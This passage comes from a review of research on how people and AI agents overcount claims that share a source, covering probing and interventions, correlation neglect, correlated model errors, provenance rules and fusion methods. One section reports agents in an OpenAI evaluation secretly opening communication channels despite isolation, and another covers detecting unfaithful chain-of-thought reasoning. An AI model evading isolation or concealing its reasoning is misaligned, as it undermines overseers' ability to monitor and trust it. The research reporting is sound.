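Ni and Zou then took agents that had given in, pushed their activations towards the original bridge, and checked whether the next word was the start of the original answer. In Qwen3.5-4B this happened 41% of the time, compared with 8% when they pushed towards an unrelated bridge. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%. In Gemma the original answer came back at most 4% of the time, no more often than with the unrelated bridge, and in Llama it never did. Pushing directly towards the original answer worked in all four models, 66% to 98% of the time.

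They chose the best push strength after seeing the results, and the difference for Qwen3.6-27B may be due to chance. The failure in Gemma doesn't prove that the model wasn't using the bridge, since a push in one direction at one point might not affect how the model uses it. For Llama, they tried the push only with the earlier answer visible, when there was hardly any sign of the bridge.

Ni and Zou call an agent that gives in but keeps its bridge a "silent dissenter", and caution that the dissent lies in a represented premise, "not a belief". The agent can't have based the answer it gave on the original bridge, because that bridge leads to a different answer. When the interventions made the bridge stronger, the Qwen models could still get from it to the original answer. To show that an agent's *first* answer had relied on the bridge, Ni and Zou would have needed to remove the bridge and see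 whether that answer changed.

Even so, the number of agents that end up agreeing is a poor measure of how many were persuaded, though this doesn't mean a system should count their hidden answers instead. Ni and Zou compared the most common stated answer with the most common answer read from activations in debates without scripted peers. After the first round of discussion, the most common stated answer was at least as accurate in every model. For Qwen3.5-4B, its accuracy was 76%, against 71% for the answer read from activations.

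### Comparing internal concepts with the written reasoning

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* describes an attempt to compare a model's internal concepts with its chain of thought more directly. The model answers each question twice, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning, and the researchers keep only the questions on which the two answers agree. The concepts are the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the activations at each answer. The researchers remove the concepts active both times from the immediate run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

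Across five models and four datasets, removing the shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost none. But among cases with above-median overlap, only 54% had an above-median effect, compared with 50% expected by chance. Some concepts with a strong effect never appeared in the written reasoning. On a question about Chinese folk art, for example, the shared concepts included one for Chinese names spelled in Roman letters.

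This test intervenes on the model, so it gives evidence about which concepts the answer depends on. However, it compares the model's computation with and without written reasoning, and doesn't check either against what the reasoning says. If a forecast depends on the credit-rating report in both cases, the report's verdict will be among the shared concepts and removing it will have a large effect. The model would then get a high faithfulness score even if its reasoning mentioned only cash flow.

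Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, use the Jacobian lens to follow a model's activations through a whole chain of thought. They compare faithful and unfaithful answers to the same question and find the words that best distinguish their activations. On one dataset, faithful reasoning was more strongly associated with words such as "provided", "statement" and "assess". A simple classifier then judges whether new answers are faithful, using the strength of these associations and how they change across layers and through the text.

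Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on faithful and unfaithful reasoning, so that guessing scores 0.5. Over five datasets, the classifier averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with those from Llama-3.1-8B. The best alternatives reached 0.655 and 0.644. Small language models that judged the text alone averaged about 0.58 and 0.50. When applied to a dataset it hadn't trained on, a classifier kept 88% to 90% of its usual score. That percentage overstates how well it transfers, because guessing would keep about two thirds.

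Most of the reasoning in these datasets came from other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen and Llama only read it, and the classifier used their activations, which can't show what GPT-4o-mini relied on except through clues in the text. The labels on one dataset depended on whether the text acknowledged a hint, and human experts labelled the other four after reading the reasoning. The classifier may be good at finding text that looks unfaithful, but its results are not evidence of what caused the original answers.

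### Information that is present but unused

Much of this work infers what a model used from what its activations contain. Researchers have doubted this inference for years. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties they don't need for the task they were trained on. In artificial tasks, models encoded such properties well above chance even when the properties were only random noise in the data.

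Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether models use the information that can be read from their activations. They studied very small models trained to close brackets in the right order. To close the brackets in "([{", a model must remember that the curly bracket opened last. The researchers could read from the activations how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of about 0.67 on harder versions of the task. When they removed the part of the activations that their probe used, the models performed just as well. When they instead blocked the single attention link from a closing bracket back to its partner, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random link.

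Sharma and colleagues' first intervention removed the number of open brackets from one place in the models but missed its use in another. When they also intervened on the calculation that determines which parts of the input the model attends to, the information did seem to help. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that the models never used it.

A probe can also depend on different features than the model's answer does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B when the model had been told to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

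Removing 16 shared features, which ranked highly for both the probe and the model, flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The shared features had a larger effect partly because the researchers chose them for their apparent influence on the answer. When they chose features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only features. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output about five times as much as removing the shared ones did, so a probe's output can change a lot while the model's answer mostly stays the same.

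So in the forecasting study, a shift in the probe is not enough to show that the model used an article. The same point may help explain why none of the interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested made it easier to predict the effect of editing a prompt.

Interventions, like tests that edit the prompt, can miss an overdetermined premise. Removing a large part of the activations may also change an answer simply by damaging the model, so Tiwari and colleagues checked that the model still gave valid answers and compared their results with random removals. A selective change in the answer is therefore much stronger evidence than no change.

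To test convincingly whether a forecasting model relied on the rating report, researchers would combine several of these steps. They would first remove the report from the prompt and see whether the forecast moved. They would then put the report back, find where the model represents the report's verdict, reverse that verdict in the activations, and compare the effect with that of an equally large random change. If the forecast moved the same way in both tests and hardly moved with the random change, a chain of thought that mentioned only cash flow would be leaving out a premise the forecast depended on. The client could run the first test herself if she controlled the prompt, but the second requires access to the model's activations, which she is unlikely to have if the agent belongs to someone else.

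## How badly do people and AI agents overcount claims from one source?

A client who knew exactly what each analyst had relied on would still have to combine their forecasts correctly. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for treating reports that share a source as if they were independent. To measure it, researchers need to know how much the reports should have changed someone's beliefs, so most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks with a known right answer.

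### Averages that contain the same number

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid people to estimate an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an imprecise figure. Participants saw A's figure directly, along with messages from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's figure with the figure from one of the other computers. The instructions explained all of this. In a control group, the intermediaries passed on the figures from B, C and D unchanged.

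Suppose A's figure is 100 and the other three are 60. Each intermediary averages A's figure with one of the others and reports 80. Someone who averages the four messages (100, 80, 80 and 80) gets 85, which overcounts A's figure because it went into all four. They could instead double each intermediary's report and subtract 100 to recover the original 60, then average the four original figures to get 70.

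Participants scored 0 if they fully corrected for the overlap and 1 if they ignored it. In the main experiment, Enke and Zimmermann found a median score of 0.68 among the 47 people with overlapping messages and 0.05 among the 47 in the control group. In the example above, a score of 0.68 means an estimate of about 80. With higher stakes, which nearly doubled people's average earnings, the median was still 0.65. It fell to 0.39 in a robustness check, and individual scores varied widely in every version.

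Most participants could do the arithmetic. In a simpler version of the task, the median score was 0, meaning no overcounting. Enke and Zimmermann also report that drawing people's attention to the overlap and the original figures had a large effect on their estimates. People seem to go wrong at the start, by taking the messages at face value, rather than in the calculation. The error persisted when participants traded assets after receiving overlapping messages, and prices were too high in rounds where the neglect made traders too optimistic.

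A newspaper reader isn't told who copied whom, so ordinary conditions are probably harder than the experimental ones. But a reader can often look up a source or ask about it, which Enke and Zimmermann's participants couldn't do.

### One source that looks like a consensus

Agreement among several people strongly influences what others believe. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults each judged 60 real-world claims after reading posts on a mock social network. Almost all of them revised their beliefs towards the consensus.

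Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people consider why sources agree. Participants read several reports that reached the same conclusion. In a "true consensus" the reports drew on independent primary sources, and in a "false consensus" they all drew on the same one. Across four experiments, participants were equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, even when they had just said that a true consensus was more believable.

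Four journalists who rely on one economist may each have vetted her, so some extra confidence in the false consensus would be reasonable. But that can't easily justify being as confident as when four journalists quote four different economists, because those journalists have presumably vetted their sources too.

A better defence of the participants is that they couldn't tell how separate the primary sources were. Four economists may all have used the same government statistics, in which case the true consensus was not much better evidence than the false one. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested this explanation in 2022. They found the illusion again when they left the relation between the primary sources unclear, but people gave more weight to the true consensus when it was clear that the sources had used separate data. So people can tell the difference, but they seem to need to be told when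 sources are independent as well as when they overlap.

### Thirty-two readings of one memo

A formula that assumes independence makes the same mistake. Bara measured the resulting error using the revenue memos described earlier, from which a small language model estimated revenue. For each of 300 invented companies, such a formula combined between 1 and 32 readings of one memo with what was already known about companies of this kind. It gave a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time.

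The range contained the true figure for 94.0% of the companies with one reading, but for only 26.3% with 32 readings of the same memo. The formula treated every reading as new information, so its range kept shrinking. Bara's figures imply that it narrowed from about 129 either side of the estimate to about 30, for companies with an average revenue of 500. The typical error also rose, from about 63 to 84. With one reading, the formula relied partly on general information about companies, but with 32 that information had almost no effect on the estimate.

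A second formula, which accounted for the shared memo but assumed that the reading errors were independent, had a success rate of 85% to 94%. Including the measured correlation of 0.719 between those errors brought the rate to between 94.0% and 95.3% for every number of readings. This is consistent with the earlier calculation that 32 readings were equivalent to about 2.8 independent reports without that correlation and 1.2 with it.

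In another experiment, Bara kept the number of reports at 16 and changed how many separate memos they came from. With a single memo, the naive formula, which assumed independence, was right for 40.0% of companies, compared with 86.0% for the formula that allowed for the shared source. With 16 memos, both were right for 92.7%. The naive formula therefore did worse because the reports repeated one another's errors, not because there were many of them.

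Bara invented the companies so that the model's training data couldn't contain anything about them. The exact figures, like the 0.719, may not apply to other models or documents. But any system that combines dependent estimates using a rule meant for independent ones should also lose accuracy, though how much will depend on how strongly the errors are correlated.

### Models that know about the overlap

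In Bara's experiments the language model only did the reading, and the overcounting came from the formula. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) had models combine reports as well as read them. Each problem had a hidden yes-or-no answer and two sources, and each source produced three reports that were each right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how strongly errors were correlated within a source, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical), which is enough information to calculate the exact probability of each answer.

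All but three of the 5,952 answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability. Claude Haiku 5.5 did much worse. The table shows how much weight it gave three agreeing reports from one source, measured in independent reports.

| Correlation | Correct value | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

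Someone who starts at even odds and hears three identical reports should end up 65% confident. Haiku's weight of 2.91 corresponds to 86%. But Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight even when they were independent, so ignoring the correlation explains only part of its error. GPT-6 Luna updated too little. It stayed close to its starting probability, and at the two middle levels it treated three agreeing reports as worth less than one report.

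Opus and Sol, the two accurate models, had reasoning switched on, while Haiku and Luna had it switched off, so the gap may be due more to reasoning than to the models themselves. Opus and Sol also had unusually complete information. When Shao and colleagues described the correlation in words instead of numbers, Opus matched the exact probability in only 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Opus was still close, treating three reports with a correlation of 0.3 as worth 1.86 instead of 1.70.

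A common remedy is to tell a model to count each source once, which helps models that overcount but harms those that don't. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were identical copies, this removed nearly all of Haiku's error. But it increased Opus's and Sol's error when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction and discarded good evidence. The added error was about a third as large as the error a perfect reasoner would have made on those problems.

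### Reprints and repeated trials

Few readers get figures on how their sources are related, especially when they read the news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026, *Copies Are Not Confirmations*) sampled 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the copies they examined came from news agencies, papers with the same owner, or syndication.

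They then gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by made-up news reports. The models had no other evidence and accepted true claims of this kind at nearly the same rates as false ones. The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
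| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 accepted many more claims after three copies of a report than after one, while the increase was not statistically significant for the Gemini models. Flash already accepted nearly every claim after one report, so it had little room to overcount. Acceptance didn't always rise with more copies. With ten copies, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 50%. Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from a single outlet, so it seems to have responded to the number of outlets.

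Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that reliably responded to the note, but it overcorrected. If three reprints are worth one report, it should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did after one report. It accepted none, as if learning that a story was a reprint had made the story less credible. Metales and colleagues had forced the models to choose between true and false in this test. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is a more sensible reaction to one unverified report.

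All four models are well behind the best available in late 2026, and a model has nothing to check a report against when the claims are about invented people. Copies of a report swayed the models less when the claims concerned facts they knew. For example, phi4 accepted 7% of such false claims when it saw no report and 24% when it saw three copies of the same report.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) used real medical papers in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, because one clinical trial often leads to several publications. One claim in their test was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines. GPT-5.5 first saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE. When asked which of two other papers came from an independent trial, it correctly chose a report of another trial, ARISE, over a later analysis of STRIVE in all ten attempts. But when it was asked in a separate conversation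 to assess the evidence for the claim, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts.

The same thing happened with two other medical topics. Krishna and colleagues then told GPT-5.5 to group the evidence by trial. On two further topics, the instruction reduced the error from four in five attempts to none, and the model still gave credit to independent trials.

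Krishna and colleagues tested only five topics, and repeating a question shows only that the model answers it consistently. They also counted it as an error whenever the model called a paper from the same trial independent, even if the paper didn't make it more confident in the claim. Still, this is the most realistic of these tests, and the result resembles what Yousif and colleagues saw in people, who said that independent sources were better but then ignored the difference. Asking which trial a paper came from draws attention to the overlap, as Enke and Zimmermann's prompts did, but asking for an assessment of a claim doesn't. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) used 500 scenarios and likewise found that a model's ability to identify a feature of the evidence is distinct from whether that feature influences its judgement.

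Even the layout of evidence affects how models count it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) split content that belonged together into separate records without changing it, and models' decisions shifted by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging records that should have stayed separate shifted decisions by a similar amount in the other direction. So if a client's software splits the credit-rating report into five search results, an AI agent may give it more weight than it would as one document.

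### Wrong in the same way without a shared document

Two models given entirely different documents can still make the same mistake, because they were trained on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

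*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher figure. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%. If 15 models made independent errors and were each right only 70% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 95% of the time.

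These percentages don't prove that the models share a specific false belief. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models, and a mistake in the answer key makes every correct model look wrong in the same way. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounts for each model's preference for certain answer positions, and its comparison of GPT-4.1 with Claude models still suggests that they share some errors. The models also tended to be confident in their shared wrong answers. But the paper's comparison covers only 46 science questions, and not every result was statistically significant.

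A client who asks three AI systems for a forecast faces the same problem. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model made predictions on 568 questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.771. By the formula for the effective number of reports, their three forecasts were equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, which would make three people's forecasts equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent ones.

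That comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the correlation depends heavily on the questions and the human range comes from earlier research, not from the same 568 questions. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will have been wrong in the same direction, however independently they worked. The models are also old by late-2026 standards, although Kim and colleagues' finding about larger models gives little reason to expect newer ones to be more independent.

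### How agents come to agree on something false

Agents that see one another's comments can also come to agree because of their guesses about what the others think. In *Phantom Consensus*, Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents a workplace decision, such as whether to approve a case, block it or send it for review. Each agent first decided alone. All four then read the same scripted comments, which hinted at a wrong answer without stating anyone's decision. They decided again and said what they thought the others had privately chosen.

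Accuracy fell in all nine models tested, from 77.6% to 61.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 77.0% to 29.2% for the small model Qwen-2.5-7B. Neutral comments barely affected Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose accuracy was 75.2% after reading them. In 77.1% of cases, its agents were wrong about what most of the others had privately decided. When Sheshanarayana and colleagues showed the agents those private decisions, 94.6% of those that had abandoned a correct answer returned to it.

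Someone who saw only the second round of votes might have counted four independent opinions, even though many of the votes came from a single set of comments. The researchers wrote those comments to mislead, so the experiment shows how a false consensus can arise but not how often it does in practice. The private decisions weren't fully independent either, because all four agents in a group ran the same model.

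A false belief also spread among AI agents in 2026 without anyone planning it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026), drawing on published investigations, describes how roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages during an evaluation by OpenAI. They came to believe that an automated scorer would read the records of their work to check whether they had solved their task legitimately. The scorer existed, but it made no such check, and passing the task didn't depend on one.

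The agents' belief that the scorer would inspect their records came from reading the evaluation's documentation. One agent asserted it, another agreed, and others planned around it. In Simon's words, "the agreement grew without the evidence growing." An agent that had seen the scorer open a record could have given the others real evidence. Some agents did learn true things by observing the scorer, but nothing they observed showed that it would inspect their records. If the agents ran on similar models, even having another agent read the documentation afresh might have added little evidence, because that agent would probably have misread it the same way.

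This case is more realistic than the experiments, since nobody scripted the false claim or chose it for its appeal. But it can't show how common such errors are, because most of the agents' messages are not public and the published accounts don't establish how often an agent questioned a claim instead of passing it on.

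## Can shared dependencies be detected or reliably declared?

A client who wants to avoid overcounting has to find out which claims share a source. She can look for signs of a shared source in what the speakers say, or ask them where their claims came from. If neither works, she can combine the claims in a way that allows for the worst-case dependence between them.

### Similar wording

The easiest method is to group reports that read alike and count each group once. Bara tested this by varying the wording and the sources separately. Each test used four reports on one of 200 invented companies, based either on a single revenue memo like those described earlier or on four separate ones. A program then replaced the explanations in the four reports with prepared text, worded either alike or differently, and left the revenue estimates unchanged.

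The grouping software converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped explanations whose numbers were close enough. Changing from similar to different wording raised the number of groups by 1.425 on average, while changing from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Adjusting the software's threshold didn't help. At a threshold Bara chose on separate data, the software merged 62% of the pairs that came from different memos but had similar wording, and separated 85% of the pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. Bara then tried every threshold that would have changed the grouping, and at least one of the two error rates was always 84.6% or higher.

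This was a harsh test, as Bara acknowledges. The prepared text described the task in general terms and contained nothing specific to any memo, so it couldn't have revealed the source. Real paraphrases of a credit-rating report would probably repeat some of its figures, including any that were wrong.

### Shared mistakes

A teacher who suspects two pupils of copying compares their wrong answers. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two pupils who work separately will often both be right but will seldom make the same mistake. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses this idea to find websites that copy one another.

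Suppose each source is wrong with probability ε, there are *n* equally likely wrong answers, and a copier copies each item with probability *c*. For each item, we can compare how likely the two sources' answers are if one copies the other and if they are independent. The ratio is the factor by which to multiply the odds of copying:

- Both give the right answer: 1 − *c* + *c*/(1 − ε)
- Both give the same wrong answer: 1 − *c* + *cn*/ε
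- They give different answers: 1 − *c*

With the values that Dong and colleagues used for real data (ε = 0.2, *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.8), these factors are 1.2, about 400 and 0.2. One shared mistake is therefore about as strong evidence of copying as 33 shared correct answers. If the client initially puts the chance of copying at 20%, one shared mistake raises it to 99%.

This is how the method distinguishes copying from shared accuracy, but it requires knowing which answers are mistakes. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating who copied whom and estimating which answers are right, using each estimate to improve the other.

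In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copied from a third, with some changes, and a majority vote gets three employers wrong. The method initially estimated an 87% chance that the other two sources were dependent, because they agreed about three researchers. That estimate fell to 18% once the method's provisional answers indicated that all three agreements were probably correct. The method identified four of the five employers correctly, and all five when it also gave more weight to accurate sources.

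Dong and colleagues then applied the method to 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books. They checked 100 of the books against the covers. A majority vote got the authors right for 71 of these, and allowing for copying raised this to 83. An extended version that also accounted for the shops' accuracy and the similarity between author lists reached 89.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that the method works less well when copiers copy from a good source, because there are few mistakes to share. Copiers are also harder to detect when they copy only some items. In one simulation, Dong and colleagues started with 25 sources and added others that conspired to spread a false value. The conspirators needed about 500 members to succeed when they copied 80% of their remaining answers from a ringleader, but only six when they copied half, because they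 looked independent. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) suggests comparing a source's accuracy on the items it shares with another source to its accuracy on the rest, since the two may differ a lot for a partial copier.

Forecasts of default work poorly for this test because they can be wrong in only one way. If two analysts are each right 70% of the time, a shared wrong forecast multiplies the odds of copying by about 2.9, and a shared right one by 1.3. The client would learn much more from the details. For example, if both analysts overstate the firm's debt by exactly the same unusual amount, they probably got the figure from the same source.

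### Giving a group of agents one vote

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, adapts this work to AI agents, many of which are variants of one underlying model. The method needs no questions with known answers, and works as follows:

1. **Group the agents.** Agents go together if they run on the same base model. If nobody knows which models they run on, the method groups agents that often give the same answers.
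2. **Share out the vote.** Each agent in a group of *k* gets a weight of 1/*k*, so the whole group counts as about one vote.
3. **Vote.** The weighted votes give each possible answer to a question a probability.
4. **Rate the agents.** An agent's reliability rises if its answers have high probabilities.
5. **Repeat.** The agents vote again, with more influence for reliable ones, until the results settle.

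Suppose three agents that copy one another are each right 70% of the time, and all three forecast default. A client who starts at 50% and counts them separately multiplies the odds of default by (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7, and ends up at 93%. Giving each agent a weight of 1/3 replaces each factor with its cube root. Together the three then multiply the odds by 0.7/0.3, which brings the client to 70%, the same as if she had heard only one of them.

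Berti-Equille tested 13 agents built on five fairly small base models. On 160 MMLU questions, the six agents that used Llama 3.2 answered 43% to 49% correctly, and the four that used Qwen 2.5 answered 76% to 83% correctly. A majority vote was right on 62.4% of the questions, and the new method on 71.6%. The gain was smaller on 10,000 questions, from 67.4% to 70.7%. On three other question sets, the method was not significantly better than a majority vote.

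Nearly all of the improvement came from the weights, since the first weighted vote did as well as the full procedure. The later rounds helped rank the agents. On MMLU, the method's reliability ratings correlated at 0.94 with the agents' true accuracy. The ratings from a standard older method, which assumes that agents err independently, correlated at −0.62 because that method counted agreement among the weak Llama agents as evidence of quality.

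This method treats agents as dependent if they share a model or often agree, even if they agree because they are right, whereas the bookshop method tries to tell copying from shared accuracy. Berti-Equille measured how this affects accuracy by running the method on thousands of smaller groups drawn from the 13 agents. On MMLU, weighting by base model beat a majority vote in 98% of randomly chosen groups when the largest family of agents was weaker than the rest, but lost to it in 84% when that family was the most accurate. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent raised the majority vote's accuracy from 61.2% to 80.8%, while the weighted method stayed at 71% to 72%.

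Looking for shared mistakes can fail when most agents make the same ones. Berti-Equille tested this method by adding artificial agents that all gave the same wrong answers to a set of science questions. Once these agents were the majority, the method treated their answers as correct, so it found no shared mistakes to penalise. Its accuracy was about 46%, while grouping the agents by base model gave about 86%. When the artificial agents hid their common origin, grouping by agreement still reached about 72%.

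Berti-Equille also tested two statistics that might predict, without known answers, whether the weights would help, but neither worked. A few known answers help more than any of these methods. Choosing the agent that did best on 20 questions with known answers gave the right answer on 80.5% of the MMLU questions. A client can use a record of her analysts' past forecasts in a similar way, provided that the new firms resemble the old ones.

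### Tracing claims to their original sources

A client can require speakers to declare the sources of their claims instead of inferring them itself. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a rule for AI agents that keep long-term memories. Such an agent may save several summaries of one document and later retrieve them as if they confirmed one another.

He and Yu record provenance as a network with an arrow from each item to whatever someone derived from it. Following the arrows backwards from a claim leads to its original sources, which have no arrows pointing to them. Let *R*(*u*) be the set of original sources behind claim *u* that the system's policy accepts. Two claims *u* and *v* count as independent only if

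*R*(*u*) ≠ ∅,  *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅  and  *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅

Each claim must have at least one accepted source, and the claims must have no accepted source in common. If claims without sources were allowed, a speaker who declared no sources would pass automatically, because there would be nothing to overlap.

In the first group of analysts, the sets are {accounts}, {bank data} and {supplier interviews}. No two overlap, so all three forecasts count as independent. In the second group, every set is {rating report}, so no two forecasts count as independent, and the wording of the arguments doesn't change either result.

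Whether two forecasts look independent can depend on how far back the record goes. If the rating agency worked from the audited accounts, those accounts are the original source for the second group. A forecast from that group is then not independent of the forecast by the analyst who read the accounts herself, but it would seem independent if the record stopped at the rating report.

The rule is also strict. Suppose the analyst who interviewed suppliers took one debt figure from the rating report. His set is {supplier interviews, rating report}, so the rule doesn't count his forecast as independent of those based on the report alone, even though his interviews are new evidence. The rule can show whether a claim has two fully separate sources. To decide how much weight to give his forecast, the client would need to know how much the debt figure affected it.

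A provenance record usually can't show what a speaker relied on, because it only records what information was available. For example, an analyst may have opened a rating report and ignored it. If the client controls what the speaker reads, a counterfactual test can show which information the speaker relied on.

He and Yu ran their rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. The system released none of the 19 unsafe statements and kept all five legitimate ones. This shows that the software follows the rules, but not that an agent could trace its own claims correctly, because the cases supplied the sources in structured form.

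### Finding every claim that falls with a premise

If the rating report turns out to be wrong, the client needs to know which of her conclusions depended on it. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a system that tracks these dependencies. A truth maintenance system (TMS) is a program that records how conclusions follow from premises while another program does the reasoning.

Each conclusion has a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. Suppose the client makes three assumptions: the accounts are accurate (A), the bank data are accurate (B) and the rating report is accurate (R).

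| Claim | What it follows from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow is weak | The accounts alone, or the bank data alone | {A}, {B} |
| Debt is high | The rating report | {R} |
| Suppliers will demand payment in advance | High debt | {R} |
| The firm will default | Weak cash flow and high debt together | {A, R}, {B, R} |

The system computes the last label by combining each set for weak cash flow with the set for high debt. It omits {A, B, R} because the firm's default already follows from a smaller set.

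To find what she would lose without a premise, the client crosses out every set that contains it and drops any claim with no sets left. Without R, she loses everything except the weak cash flow. Without A, she loses nothing, because the bank data support the same conclusions. The label therefore handles cases where either of two premises is sufficient, which the simple test of withdrawing one at a time gets wrong. It also reveals a hidden dependency, because R appears in every set for default. The forecast needs the rating report, however many analysts confirm the weak cash flow.

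The system also handles contradictions. If the bank data and the rating report can't both be right, it records {B, R} as a "nogood" and removes it from every label. The forecast of default then depends on {A, R} alone, and the claims about cash flow and debt don't change.

The main drawback is that labels can grow very long, even though de Kleer's system doesn't list all of the up to 2ⁿ combinations of *n* assumptions. If a conclusion needs 20 steps and each step has two alternative supports, its label can contain over a million sets.

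Labels also depend on someone recording the reasoning. Cho and Gupta (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, give an example from a related system that decides whether old test results still apply. A test of a backup tool checks that the backup file exists and is undamaged, but nobody records that it must also be possible to restore the backup. A database upgrade then makes that impossible, and the system still approves the tool because every recorded premise holds. Similarly, if an analyst relied on the rating report but wrote down only the accounts, the label would be {A}. This would be correct for the argument she gave, but it would omit the report she relied on.

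### Caution when the overlap is unknown

Sometimes the client knows how accurate each estimate is but not how far the estimates share their errors. Engineers face this problem when they merge readings from several sensors, and one of their solutions is covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997. For two estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with error variances *v*₁ and *v*₂, the combined variance *v* and estimate *x* are

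1/*v* = ω/*v*₁ + (1 − ω)/*v*₂

*x* = *v*[ω*x*₁/*v*₁ + (1 − ω)*x*₂/*v*₂]

where ω is a number between 0 and 1, chosen to make *v* as small as possible.

Suppose two analysts estimate a firm's debt at £100 million and £110 million, each with a typical error of £10 million, or a variance of 100. Covariance intersection with ω = ½ gives £105 million with a variance of 100. Assuming the analysts' errors are independent also gives £105 million, but with a variance of 50. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the true variance of the average is 50(1 + ρ), which is at most 100. Covariance intersection therefore never understates the variance, as long as the analysts' own variances are right.

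For a single figure, covariance intersection can't give a lower variance than the better of the two estimates. It does better with several figures at once. Suppose one analyst estimates debt with a variance of 1 and revenue with a variance of 9, while the other estimates debt with a variance of 9 and revenue with a variance of 1. If each analyst's error on debt is uncorrelated with their error on revenue, covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 for each figure, or 3.6 in total, compared with 10 for either analyst alone.

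With covariance intersection, the client discards good evidence whenever the sources are independent. Averaging the estimates of ten independent analysts, each with a typical error of £10 million, would reduce the typical error to about £3.2 million, but covariance intersection would still give £10 million. Using it is the same choice as always treating the second analyst in Bara's theorem as a copy.

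Bara recommends this caution only if the dependence is unknown, and notes that less is needed when the dependence is partly known. Suppose the client learns that both analysts used the same document, that it accounts for 36 of each analyst's variance of 100, and that their other errors were independent. The variance of their average is then 36 + 64/2 = 68, compared with 50 for independent analysts and 100 in the worst case. So a provenance record can be useful even when it shows that two sources overlap.

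Another cautious response is to check more before accepting an agreement. In *ECMR*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a controller that can stop a group of agents from finishing when they agree confidently for narrow or duplicated reasons, and then ask for a check, a challenge or a different kind of evidence. With the controller, the rate of confident answers that were wrong or unsupported was 17.0%, compared with 40.7% when a model answered directly. But the rate was about 22% when the same agents followed a fixed schedule, so most of the improvement didn't come from reacting to suspicious agreement. The controller also has to use the agents' discussion to judge whether their reasons are independent, and differences in wording could mislead it as they misled Bara's grouping software.

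### What a source record can't rule out

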